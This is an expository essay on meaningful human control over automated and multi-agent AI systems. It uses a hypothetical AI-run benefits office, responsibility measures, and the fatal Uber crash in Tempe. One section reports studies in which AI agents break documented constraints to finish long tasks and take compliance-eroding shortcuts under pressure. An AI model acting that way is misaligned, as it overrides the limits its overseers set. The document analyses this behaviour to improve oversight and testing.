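*CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on AI models that interpret pictures. In the scenario, an automated car is stuck behind a cyclist on a narrow road. The opposite lane is empty, but double solid lines forbid overtaking. The researchers asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family what the car should do, with and without a statement of thirteen kinds of human reasons, such as safety, legality, efficiency and comfort. They ran each version thirty times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Then they kept the instructions and the picture fixed and varied circumstances such as how soon an oncoming car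 would arrive and whether another vehicle was waiting behind.

Giving the models the reasons moved their decisions towards those that human experts had recommended, though the models were more sensitive to some circumstances than to others. The researchers had first picked the model and prompt style that agreed with the experts most often, which makes the agreement less impressive. They also supplied all thirteen reasons together, so the test could not show which ones mattered.

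Most of the experts recommended overtaking, which is illegal on that road. Their answers would have been wrong under a test based on the legislator's reasons. Suryana and colleagues therefore had to decide whose reasons count before measuring anything.

The threshold is also partly a moral choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no system will respond correctly every time, and they expect more from some systems than from others. A hospital robot should respond better to signs of distress than a shop robot. The benefits office needs two thresholds, because its two possible errors are not equally bad. Suppose the council decides that the office must pay at least 95 of every 100 families whose files contain somebody else's wages, and must stop payments to at least 80 of every 100 families with undeclared wages of their own.

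### Testing the benefits office

Suppose a tester prepares 100 pairs of files for each of four reasons and mixes them into the caseworkers' normal work over several weeks. The tester blocks the letters, so no real family loses money.

| Reason | Owner | What the tester changes | What should happen | Pairs in which it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use wage records that fit the name rule | Integrator | The name on a record, so that it no longer fits | The records agent leaves the record out | 100 of 100 |
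| Flag files that score above the threshold | Data lead | The threshold, from just below the file's score to just above it | The flag disappears | 100 of 100 |
| Pay when a reviewer reverses the flag | Caseworker | The reviewer's decision | The letters agent sends nothing | 100 of 100 |
| Stop payments only to families with undeclared income | City council | The owner of the wages, from the claimant to someone with a similar name and another date of birth | The office pays instead of suspending | 13 of 100 |

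Each of the three agents always follows its own instruction, so an inspector who tested them one by one would have approved them all, even though the office as a whole defeats the council's purpose.

The records from each stage show how this happened. In all 100 of the council's pairs, the records agent added the wages to both files because it matches only on names. The scoring agent then gave both files in each pair the same score, flagging both in 94 pairs and neither in 6. Caseworkers upheld the flag for all 94 families with undeclared wages of their own. They reversed it for 13 of the 94 families with somebody else's wages, after noticing the date of birth.

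The office therefore stopped 94 of the 100 payments it should have stopped, above its threshold of 80. But it made only 19 of the 100 payments it should have made, when the threshold was 95. Six of those 19 were made by luck, since in those pairs the office also paid the family with undeclared wages. If the tester had used only families with undeclared wages, the office would have looked very good, like the program that recognised wolves.

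These rates mean little without the number of families they affect. If fifty such files arrive each day, about forty families a day wrongly lose their payments. Even an office that just met the threshold of 95 would wrongly stop payments to two or three families a day.

The director's savings target is missing from the table because no agent uses it. If the director halves the target, nothing changes until the data lead raises the threshold. To test whether the function follows the director, the tester would have to lower the target and see whether the data lead responds. If the data lead didn't respond, the failure would be in communication between two people, which no test of the software could detect.

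Some reasons also can't be tested with pairs alone. Confusion between families probably affects people with common surnames most, and the council might object to that pattern even if the total number of errors were small. As with the group leader's students, no single case would reveal the pattern, so the tester would have to count a month's suspensions by surname.

The office could improve its result by making the records agent compare dates of birth. It could also remove the difficult cases. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot safely deal with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control on a road where it never meets them. Similarly, if each claimant had the same unique number in every public register, the agents would never have to match names. Either way, the tester should run the same pairs again after the change.

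### Constraints in long tasks and between agents

The office's agents do short tasks with one main instruction each. Agents with longer tasks often have a goal and several constraints that can conflict with it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied this conflict in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, using long operations tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a documented constraint.

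Developers encourage persistence, the tendency to keep working until a task is complete, because it improves performance on long tasks. Across four models, the violation rate was 29.2 per cent without persistence and 58.3 per cent with it. The rate stayed high when the user was silent, agreed with the agent, or said that they trusted it. It fell to roughly the level without persistence only when the user asked for the basis of each action before allowing the next.

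Every task contained a conflict, so these figures do not measure how often agents break rules in ordinary work. Even with the questioning user, agents still broke rules in more than a quarter of cases. A caseworker who approves 98 per cent of the flags is much more like the agreeing user than the questioning one.

The wording of a constraint may matter too. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in 4,416 trials with simulated tools, agents increasingly broke rules that forbid an action as the context grew longer, but kept following rules that require one. If the same is true at the benefits office, agents would keep following "send the letters by six" after they had stopped following "do not send a letter when the match is doubtful". The study scored the agents' output by matching fixed text patterns, which makes the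 results easy to repeat but could miss violations worded in unexpected ways.

Delegation adds another risk because agents pass constraints to each other in ordinary language. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) argues that a constraint can lose its force as agents summarise and reinterpret it, even if the final answer seems to comply. The paper calls this constraint drift but doesn't measure it. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) found evidence consistent with it by checking agents' full records of tool use against rules drawn from regulations. Under pressure, agents often succeeded at their tasks while their compliance fell sharply, and some of the most successful ones took shortcuts, especially when several agents worked together. Agents tended to comply better when they had to reason between actions or debate each other than when they worked in a simple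 hierarchy. This comparison used GPT-4o, now an old model, so newer agents may behave differently.

A tester should therefore check whether the system still follows a constraint after every handover and late in a long task, with a reviewer who asks no questions. To test the letters agent, the tester could mark one match as doubtful near the end of an evening's 392 letters, when nobody is watching.

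## Testing whether one person understands the system and answers for it

A tester who runs pairs of files through the benefits office can discover that it stops payments to entitled families. The test does not show whether anyone who runs the office knows this and also knows that the families may hold them to account. The tracing condition of meaningful human control requires at least one such person.

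### The drunk driver

A drunk driver who cannot brake in time is still responsible for the crash, because she chose to drink when she knew that she would be driving and that drunk drivers cause serious accidents. She would have an excuse if people were responsible only for what they could control at that moment. Philosophers say that her responsibility traces back to her choice to drink. Manuel Vargas, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote, wrote that nearly everyone in the debate about free will appeals to tracing "with equal enthusiasm".

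Tracing can also clear a person of responsibility. If somebody secretly drugged the driver's tea or tampered with her brakes, the responsibility traces to them instead. Something similar happens when one person sets up another's choice. In a well-known philosophical case, a captain orders a man called Jim to pick one prisoner for execution, and will shoot all the prisoners if Jim refuses. The philosopher Kamm argues that the captain is responsible, not Jim, because the threat comes from the captain. The caseworker at the benefits office is in a far milder version of Jim's position, since other people decided she would have 4.8 minutes for each file.

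### The pilot's check before the flight

The drunk driver is one person acting at two different times, whereas with an automated system, other people and machines come between the early choice and the result. Van den Hoven had earlier discussed a pilot whose aircraft has a collision-avoidance system, which coordinates with other aircraft and steers the plane to safety. In a split-second emergency, the pilot normally defers to the system. He can override it, and there are policies on when he should, for example when the pilot of the other plane has obviously overridden his own system.

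If a pilot ought to avoid a collision but the system prevents him, he seems to have an excuse. Van den Hoven replies that the pilot should have checked before the flight whether he would be able to do his job in that cockpit, or had somebody else inspect it. If he could have checked and didn't, his responsibility for the collision traces back to the missed check, much as a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash traces back to her drinking.

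No pilot can check everything himself, so he relies on engineers, inspectors, mechanics and office staff. They have a second-order responsibility, a duty to make sure that someone else can carry out his or her own duty. If the pilot did all he reasonably could and a mechanic did not, the mechanic may be responsible. The designers also have a duty to make the pilot's check possible and not unduly difficult.

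The caseworker could have done part of such a check on her first day by working out how little time she would have for each file and telling her manager. She could not have found out which matches were doubtful, because whoever specified the files did not include a mark to show it.

### Both parts in one person

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these ideas into a requirement for whole systems. A system meets the tracing condition only if at least one person involved in its design or use meets both of these requirements:

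1. The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world.
2. The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that other people may rightly blame them or react in some other moral way, given the system's effects and the person's own role.

The same person must understand the system and accept responsibility for its effects at the same time. An engineer who understands a system perfectly but thinks its effects are somebody else's business does not meet this condition, nor does a minister who accepts full responsibility for a system she doesn't understand.

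The condition applies before anything has gone wrong, unlike the search for a culprit after a crash. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want there always to be someone able and motivated to prevent harm, so the benefits office could fail the test even on a day when every letter is correct.

The phrase "in a position to understand" needs a limit, because otherwise it would cover anyone who could in theory have asked the right question. On a reasonable reading, the person must have a reason to ask, know whom to ask, and be able to understand the answer in time to use it. The director of the benefits office only had to ask the data lead for the number of flags, so the director was in a position to understand how rushed the reviews were. Nobody at the office was in a position to understand the new name rule, because only the integrator had a record of the change.

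### Programmers and commanders

An organization can fail the test even when its members together have all the understanding it needs. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, the programmers of an autonomous weapon know its limits well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that military commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they overrate the weapon because they lack training or experience. Nobody intends to misuse it. There is still a responsibility gap, because nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use.

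A strict procedure may not close this gap. The legal scholar Roorda suggested that commanders keep enough control over autonomous weapons if they follow NATO's targeting procedures, even when no human takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control something from a distance, but they doubt that commanders can do everything the procedures demand. They cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, on what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous drone. The general would need to know:

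- the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power, and whether civilians may be nearby
- whether it can comply with the laws of war in that particular place
- whether the mission calls for closer human supervision
- whether the staff could switch it off immediately
- whether the enemy could tamper with its software
- how well its operators have been trained

The general may be ordered to assess all this and still lack the knowledge to do it. The general may also not feel responsible, even with a legal duty, because people who rely on computers for their decisions may feel less responsible for the consequences.

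At the benefits office, understanding of the system and responsibility for it are split among three people. Suppose an interviewer speaks to them shortly before the family loses its payment. The integrator's engineer knows that the looser name rule will sometimes match the wrong people, but assumes that the office's reviewers will catch the mistakes and that any they miss are the office's responsibility. The data lead knows that the threshold produces about 400 flags a day, but thinks that accurate files are the integrator's job and that finding enough reviewers is the director's. The director expects to answer to the council if something goes wrong, but believes that the caseworkers carefully examine every flagged file.

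The office could teach the system to the person who feels responsible, or give responsibility to someone who already understands it. The engineer understands only the matching, so making the engineer answerable would leave the reviews to someone who has never seen one. Teaching the director would be better, since the director already has authority over most of the function.

### Turning the condition into a procedure

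Researchers on automated driving have done much of the work to make the condition measurable. Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, developed a mathematical approach that they present as a first quantifiable version of meaningful human control. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* uses an "evaluation cascade table" to identify places where nobody meets the tracing condition. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, explains that a cascade evaluates how far each person involved can exert meaningful control and produces a score.

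Checking the candidates one at a time suits the tracing condition, because the same person must meet both parts of it. *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2021) also examines control separately for each person involved. A single score for a whole system would be riskier if it combined different people's strengths. The weapon in the example above might score well because its programmers understand it and its commanders accept responsibility for it.

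Calvert's own framework has no numerical scale. It rests on nine principles that Calvert drew from work on weapons, cars, healthcare and several related ideas about control. Somebody who wants to apply it goes through five steps:

1. Divide the system into parts, and sort them by how close they are to its day-to-day operation.
2. For the close parts, identify the people and machines that operate the system, and ask how they could improve with experience.
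3. For the distant parts, identify the designers, regulators and others who can influence the system, and ask what they could change.
4. Follow the chain of control from each person to the system, check that person's knowledge and ability, and decide where the system needs a back-up.
5. Check how the system follows human reasons, and who can correct it when it does not.

Calvert's version of the tracing condition requires people to be able to act as well as understand, and Calvert suggests using training or licences to check this. A back-up is also useful, because if only one person at the benefits office understood the function, the office would stop meeting the condition whenever that person was ill. The fourth step would also show that the integrator can change the name rule without the change reaching the director or the caseworkers. Calvert offers the framework as guidance and expects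 people in each field to fill in the details.

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) instead describes four properties that a system should have. It illustrates them with an automated car and a program that scores job applicants' video interviews.

- **An explicit moral domain.** The designers describe the situations in which the system can and ought to operate, and the AI agent stays within them. A person can use a hammer as a weapon, but ought to use it only for nails.
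- **Compatible pictures.** The people and the AI agents have matching representations of the task, their roles and each other's limits. This fails if a driver believes the car is in control while the car treats the driver as in control.
- **Ability and authority.** Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager who signs off the program's recommendations without assessing the applicants has the authority to hire but not the ability to control the choice.
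- **Explicit links to responsible people.** Anyone who takes a decision with moral implications should be aware of their responsibility, even if software carries the decision out. An investigator should also be able to work back easily from any result to the human decisions behind it.

They think a system that completely lacks one of these properties is not under meaningful human control, but that having all four may not be enough. Each property comes in degrees, and they set no general threshold for how much is enough.

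### Scoring three people at the benefits office

The four properties describe systems, so a tester has to turn each into a question about a person. In the table below, 0 means "not at all", 1 means "partly" and 2 means "fully". The scores are based on the interviews held shortly before the payment was lost.

| Question | Engineer | Data lead | Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person know which cases the office should not leave to the agents? | 0: has never seen the benefit rules | 1: knows the benefit rules, but not which matches are doubtful | 1: knows the benefit rules, but not which matches are doubtful |
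| Does this person have an accurate picture of what the agents and reviewers can do? | 1: knows the name rule, but not the review time | 1: knows the number of flags, but not the name rule | 0: knows neither the name rule nor the review time |
| Does this person have the ability and authority to change or stop the function? | 1: can change the name rule | 1: can move the threshold | 1: can stop the agents, but would not know when to |
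| Does this person accept responsibility for the results, and do records link the results to their decisions? | 0: thinks the results are the office's business | 0: thinks other people answer for them | 1: expects to answer for them, but the records are incomplete |

Everyone has at least one 0, so nobody passes. Totals would hide this, since the director and the data lead each have three points and look equally good. Taking the best score in each row would be even more misleading, because the office would then have a 1 for every property and seem to be under some control, even though no person would have that control.

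Interviews alone are a weak basis for scoring the second row, because people may overrate their own understanding. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* combines questionnaires with measurements of how drivers behave. An office could do something similar by asking each person to predict the results of the tracking test before seeing them. Suppose the director predicts that the office would pay at least 95 of the 100 families whose files contain somebody else's wages, but it paid 19. The director would deserve a 0 until they learned this number and the reasons for it, and might deserve a 0 again if somebody changed the system.

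### Vargas's objection

Vargas doubts that tracing works as widely as its popularity suggests, because the later harm may not have been foreseeable at the time of the earlier choice. The drunk driver is an easy case, because everyone knows that alcohol impairs driving. But the director set the savings target eight months before the lost payment and seven months before the integrator loosened the name rule. If the investigator traces the lost payment back to the savings target, the director seems to take the blame for something nobody could have predicted at the time.

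One reply is that foresight doesn't have to be so exact. The drunk driver can foresee that she may hit a car without knowing which one. By Thompson's standard of negligence, the director likewise only had to expect that hurried reviewers would miss mistakes. This reply would be much weaker if an agent did something of a kind nobody had seen before.

A better reply, at least for a continuing function, is that the director decides every day to keep the agents running, if only by doing nothing, so the investigator doesn't have to go back to one early choice. A director who hears about each change can be responsible for yesterday's decision to carry on, as well as for a target set eight months ago.

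That depends on keeping the director's understanding up to date. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, describe two ways to improve control over time. In proximal updating, the user or the system learns from experience. In distal updating, someone such as a designer or regulator deliberately changes the system or the user's training. Either kind of update can also leave someone's understanding of the system out of date. The looser name rule was a distal update that nobody explained to the office. If the caseworkers have gradually learned to agree with the agents, that is a proximal update, and the director may not have noticed it either.

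If nobody tells the director about a change, Vargas's objection still has force. The director may then be to blame for not arranging to be told, but that is a different and often smaller fault.

### One person for each decision or one for all

"At least one human" is a weak requirement for a function that involves hundreds of decisions. The original condition requires understanding but not power. A junior analyst who helped build a system, understands it completely and worries about its victims would satisfy the condition even if nobody ever listened to her. Calvert's version and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' third property both exclude her because she can't act on what she knows.

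There is also an ambiguity about how much the one person has to understand. Two statements sound similar:

- For every decision, there is somebody who understands it and answers for it.
- There is somebody who understands every decision and answers for all of them.

The first statement can be true of an office where one person understands the name rule, another the threshold and a third the staffing, but nobody knows how they combine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that every action of a system should be traceable to at least one human, who could be a different person for each action. That requirement may be enough for a single weapon under a single commander, but for a function with many hands, only the second statement describes a person in command.

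The philosopher Sven Nyholm proposed finding the people most responsible for what an automated car does by asking who supervises the car, who can start, take over or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to monitor it, and who understands how it works. De Jong (2019) points out in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* that these may be different people. For example, a driver may choose to go to the grocery store while the car company's software chooses the route. If the car crashes on the way, the driver and the company's programmers have each worked with the car but not with each other. An investigator can identify all of them and still not know how to divide the responsibility.

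Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want everyone who makes morally significant decisions about a system's design, deployment or use to show that they understand its effects, and they want a record of every relevant decision. They acknowledge that this may be more demanding than the original condition. At the benefits office, it would improve on that condition by covering the engineer and the data lead as well as the director. But understanding their own decisions wouldn't show any of them how the decisions combine, so the office also needs one person who understands the whole system.

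### Chains that nobody fully understands

It may be impossible for one person to have that view. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) discusses a related difficulty in research. It adapts the tracking and tracing conditions to scientists' control over their methods, leaves out the moral side, and treats both conditions as matters of degree.

In psychiatry, for example, an expert can help choose which features of a brain scan a model should use, such as the thickness of the cortex. Other psychiatrists can follow and criticise this choice. If the model constructs its own features, they may not correspond to anything psychiatrists recognise, and tracing becomes much harder. In a chain of AI agents, one model's uninterpretable output may become the next model's input, so the difficulty can grow with every step.

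Ratti thinks a model's opacity matters more for some purposes than for others. Cancer researchers cannot get an explanation of the mechanism behind a tumour from a large model, but they can still use it to sort tumours into types, because they can compare its classes with clinical and laboratory measures. People also choose the model's data and decide which errors matter most, so an opaque model is never wholly outside their control.

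The same distinction helps with the tracing condition, which concerns what a system can do and what effects it may have. The director needs to know how often the office stops the wrong payments, which families suffer most, and what makes the errors more frequent. Tests can supply much of this information, and the director does not have to know how the vendor's model works inside.

Tests can give people a reliable idea of what a system might do only in circumstances that somebody thought to test. A researcher who misclassifies a tumour sample can usually run the analysis again, but a family may need its money the same week. If no amount of testing gives anyone a reliable idea of what a chain of agents might do, nobody meets the first part of the condition, which is to understand the system. The organization should then shorten the chain, limit it to cases that people understand, or not use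 it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues likewise say that people must be able to decide that an AI agent is unacceptable in a particular context.

### Shared understanding in a team

Another answer is to divide the understanding among several people. Ratti's tracing condition allows for "one or more scientists", and Ratti describes specialists who together monitor the components of a system. Whether a team can satisfy the moral version depends on what its members share. It is not enough for every necessary piece of knowledge to exist somewhere in the team, because the programmers and commanders already had that much between them.

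A team can, however, make it possible for one member to understand the whole system. The pilot doesn't service the engines, but he knows what he needs to find out and who can tell him. Similarly, the director could rely on the data lead for the threshold and on the engineer for the name rule. Each would have to explain what their part does to families, and the director would have to be able to combine their explanations.

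A tester can ask the director a question that no specialist could answer alone, such as what happens to a family with a common surname on the busiest day of the month. The director may take a day and consult anyone. If the director gives a correct answer, can explain it, and accepts that the family may hold the director to account for it, that is good evidence that the office meets the condition. If the director only forwards three technical reports, the office probably doesn't meet it.

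It is hardest for one person to understand the system and answer for it when the people involved are not really a team. In de Jong's example, the driver and the programmers have different goals and no common chain of command, and the same is true of the vendor, the integrator and the office. The engineer had no particular reason to call the director about a name rule. For the director to understand the whole function, the integrator would have to explain each change to the office before making it.

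## Checking whether the supervisor can change the result

A director who understands the whole function may still be unable to change what it does before the evening's letters go out. The caseworkers may be unable to as well, although the office would probably name them as the agents' supervisors if asked. Organizations often name a supervisor because a law requires human oversight, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems. A tester has to find out whether that person has the time, information and authority to change the result, and real alternatives to choose from.

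### Signs that a supervisor has little control

The tester can find out how long a proper review takes by letting experienced caseworkers review a sample of files without a deadline. Suppose they take 15 minutes per file on average, because they compare dates of birth and sometimes phone an employer. Four caseworkers have 1,920 minutes in a day, enough for 128 files, but the office sends them 400. Reviewing all of them properly would take 13 caseworkers. The director doesn't review files, so the director's available time runs from the first sign of trouble until the letters agent sends the letters.

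Supervisors also need to see the earlier steps that could have gone wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a reviewer who looks at a short summary of an AI agent's software changes after all the tests have passed. The reviewer may never have seen the agent's riskiest decisions. The caseworkers have the same problem with doubtful matches. A tester could mark these matches in half of a batch of files and count how many more mistakes the caseworkers catch in that half.

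It is easy to overestimate a supervisor's authority from an organization chart. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, in which the system can carry on after a reviewer records a rejection, from an effective gate, in which the rejection changes what the system can do next. Rejecting something and watching what happens shows which kind of review is in place. The letters agent obeyed all 100 reversals in the tracking test, so the caseworkers have an effective gate for single payments, but they have none for the name rule. A caseworker who noticed that the records agent had confused ten families could save those ten payments, but the agent would go on confusing others. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) discusses this as a "double bind", in which an organization gives someone a role without enough authority to control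 the process.

Some supervisors are free to disagree but are penalized when they do. Suppose a caseworker at the benefits office can let a flag stand with one click, but reversing it requires a written explanation that takes six minutes. That is more time than she has for the next family's whole file. The requirement works as a penalty for reversing flags, even if nobody intended it as one. The tester should also look at staff targets and find out what happened to the last person who stopped something.

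A low reversal rate is a warning sign, but it may be justified. The caseworkers reverse 2 per cent of flags, which would be about right if 98 per cent were correct. The tester therefore has to compare the reversals with an independent check of the suspensions. If one suspension in ten is wrong, the caseworkers miss about 39 mistakes a day and make only 8 reversals. The tester can also compare months. If the looser name rule produced many new mistakes and the reversal rate stayed at 2 per cent, the caseworkers were not responding to the mistakes.

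### Measuring how much the reviewers determine

Douer and Meyer quantify a supervisor's contribution as causal responsibility, the share of the uncertainty about the result that remains once the automation's output is known. This share is 0 if the output always determines the result and 1 if the result doesn't depend on the output.

They measure uncertainty by entropy, a quantity from information theory:

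H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here Z is the result, p(z) is the probability of each possible result z, and the sum runs over all of them. A result that is certain has an entropy of 0, and the toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, for someone who knows the automation's output Y. The person's share is then:

H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

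At the benefits office, Y is whether the agents flag a payment and Z is whether the office suspends it. The calculation takes three steps:

1. The office suspends 392 of 4,000 payments, or 9.8 per cent. The entropy of the result is −0.098 log₂ 0.098 − 0.902 log₂ 0.902, which is about 0.463 bits.
2. The 3,600 payments without a flag always go out, so no uncertainty remains about them. Of the 400 flagged payments, the office suspends 98 per cent, which leaves 0.141 bits of uncertainty. Flagged payments are a tenth of the total, so the average is 0.1 × 0.141, or about 0.014 bits.
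3. The caseworkers' share is 0.014/0.463, or about 3 per cent.

The caseworker who let this family's flag stand had a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. This is compatible with Douer and Meyer's figure, because Chockler and Halpern's measure applies to one known result, while Douer and Meyer's is an average over many cases. She could have saved the family's payment, even though caseworkers as a group rarely change what the agents propose.

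Douer and Meyer used their formula to predict how much a rational operator would contribute when an automated weapon proposes targets. The operator's share depends mainly on how well the operator and the automation can each tell targets from other objects. In their example, the operator always makes the final decision, but the operator's share falls below 20 per cent once the automation is more than twice as good at telling them apart, because a rational operator mostly follows a much better detector. The share rises if the automation's designers and the operator disagree strongly about which errors are worse, because the operator then has a reason to rely less on the automation.

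### What the 3 per cent leaves out

Caseworkers can raise their share without doing any good. If they decided every flag by tossing a coin, their share would be 35 per cent, more than ten times what it is now. But if every flag were correct and they confirmed each one after an hour's careful work, their share would be 0, the same as if they had never opened the files.

In the tracking test, the caseworkers reversed only mistaken flags, but they reversed too few of them.

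The formula leaves out the people who set up the function. Suppose the data lead raises the threshold so that the agents flag 200 payments a day, and the caseworkers still reverse 2 per cent. The office then suspends 196 payments instead of 392, but the caseworkers' share falls only from 3.1 to 2.5 per cent, and the data lead has no share. This omission is serious for a function with many hands, because a threshold can affect the result more than any number of reviews.

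The caseworkers' share also depends on what the tester counts as the automation's output. The calculation above counts only the flag, whereas Douer and Meyer's general formula includes everything the automation has collected and worked out. Extra information can't increase the remaining uncertainty, so the general formula would put the share at 3 per cent at most. The share could be 0 if the caseworkers always reversed a flag when the dates of birth differed, because the records agent already has those dates. The caseworkers would then get no credit for noticing a difference that the agent ignored.

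Douer and Meyer acknowledge that they leave out time, so a person who must approve each action can get the same score as one who may only veto it, even though the difference could decide the result when time is short. They also acknowledge assuming that the system's behaviour is stable, so the benefits office should calculate separate figures for the months before and after the new name rule.

I would use the measure as a warning. A share near 0 means the reviewers hardly affect the result, and the tester then has to find out whether this is because the agents are good or because the reviewers can't correct them.

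### Predicted, measured and felt contributions

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested their predictions on students in Tel Aviv. The students played quality inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed an automated system's conclusion. The students lost twice as many points for accepting a defective item as for rejecting a good one.

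Sixty students took part in the first experiment. Half saw rectangles that were hard to tell apart, and the other half had an easier task. Everyone worked with both a weak system, which classified 69 per cent of items correctly, and a strong one, which classified 87 per cent correctly. In the second experiment, 30 students with the hard task used two strong systems. One had a suitable threshold, and the other raised so many false alarms that only about half of the items it marked as defective were defective.

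| Student's task | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Strong | 47% | 60% |
| Hard (second experiment) | Strong, suitable threshold | 12% | 43% |
| Hard (second experiment) | Strong, many false alarms | 73% | 85% |

The predictions were mostly good, but students who had the hard task and a strong system with a suitable threshold contributed far more than they should have. They overrated their own judgment and would have done better by just obeying the light, so a larger human share doesn't necessarily mean better supervision.

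The students' ratings of their contribution closely followed the measured shares. Those with the hard task rated theirs 2.5 out of 7 with the strong system and 4.3 with the weak one. A further analysis suggested the ratings depended more on how good the students thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. If that is true of caseworkers, a system that merely looks impressive could make them feel that their judgment hardly matters.

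These ratings concerned reliance and contribution, so they don't show how much blame the students would have accepted. The students also learned after every decision whether they had been right, whereas the caseworkers usually never find out and so have much less chance to discover how good the agents are. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), another application of the measure, likewise leaves more complex automation to future work.

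### The fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own automated driving system, and a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), together with a summary in Smart Cities Dive, gives this sequence:

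- **5.6 seconds before impact:** The system detected Herzberg. The car was travelling at about 45 miles an hour.
- **1.2 seconds before:** The system recognised that a collision was imminent.
- **About 1 second before:** Vasquez looked back at the road. She had been looking down towards her phone.
- **0.02 seconds before:** Vasquez began to steer left. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

The system tracked Herzberg the whole time but kept changing its classification of her. It never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. According to Fortune (2019), its design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

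Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. Uber's own system could not use emergency braking to make an unavoidable crash less severe, because the designers relied on the driver to step in.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of the tests also contributed. The board investigates to prevent accidents and does not assign legal blame.

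Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as Shepardson (2023) reported in *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

### The moral crumple zone

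The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. This is usually the operator nearest to the harm, and the blame they take protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Douer and Meyer use the term for people whom designers keep in the loop to handle unexpected events, even when those people may be unable to do so.

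Tempe fits this description only in part. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so Vasquez had some control and was not merely a scapegoat. But she had no control over what the system could recognise, when it would brake, or whether Volvo's safety features were on. The people who made those decisions could have saved Herzberg by deciding differently. Fortune reported that Uber later told the NTSB its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

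A piece in the Arizona State Law Journal asks whether it is reasonable to expect anybody to respond instantly when an automated car endangers someone. In this case, expecting constant attention seems less reasonable than expecting a fast reaction. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of the test route. The NTSB called the driver's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", so Uber should have expected some of its drivers to become distracted.

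A tester therefore has to ask both what an attentive supervisor could do and what an ordinary supervisor will do after weeks in the job. If an attentive person could not have changed the result, the supervisor has an excuse. If an attentive person could have, but most people in the job would have stopped paying attention, the people who designed the job are partly to blame, and the supervisor may be too.

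The tester can check this at the benefits office by giving the 94 wrongly flagged files from the tracking test to caseworkers with no time limit. Suppose they reverse 80 of the flags, while caseworkers on the normal schedule reversed 13. That would suggest that the files contain enough information to catch most of the mistakes and that caseworkers miss them because of the normal workload. Telling the caseworkers to be more careful would then help very little, and it would make them easier to blame for later mistakes.

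### Feeling in control and feeling responsible

Asking supervisors whether they feel in control is easy, but the answers may be misleading. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* reports an experiment in which 24 people drove a simulated car that controlled its own speed and could help with the steering. On each of eight automated trips, the steering silently failed and the car headed for a motorcycle, so the driver had to intervene. On half of these trips, the driver and the automation steered together, while on the others the automation stopped steering when the driver turned the wheel firmly enough. The drivers rated their control and responsibility after each trip.

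The data confirmed only one of the 15 links the researchers had predicted between how people drove and how they felt. Drivers were less likely to feel that the car understood them when they and the automation pushed the wheel in opposite directions. But the car followed a fixed path whatever the driver intended, so a person can feel that a system is following their intentions when it isn't.

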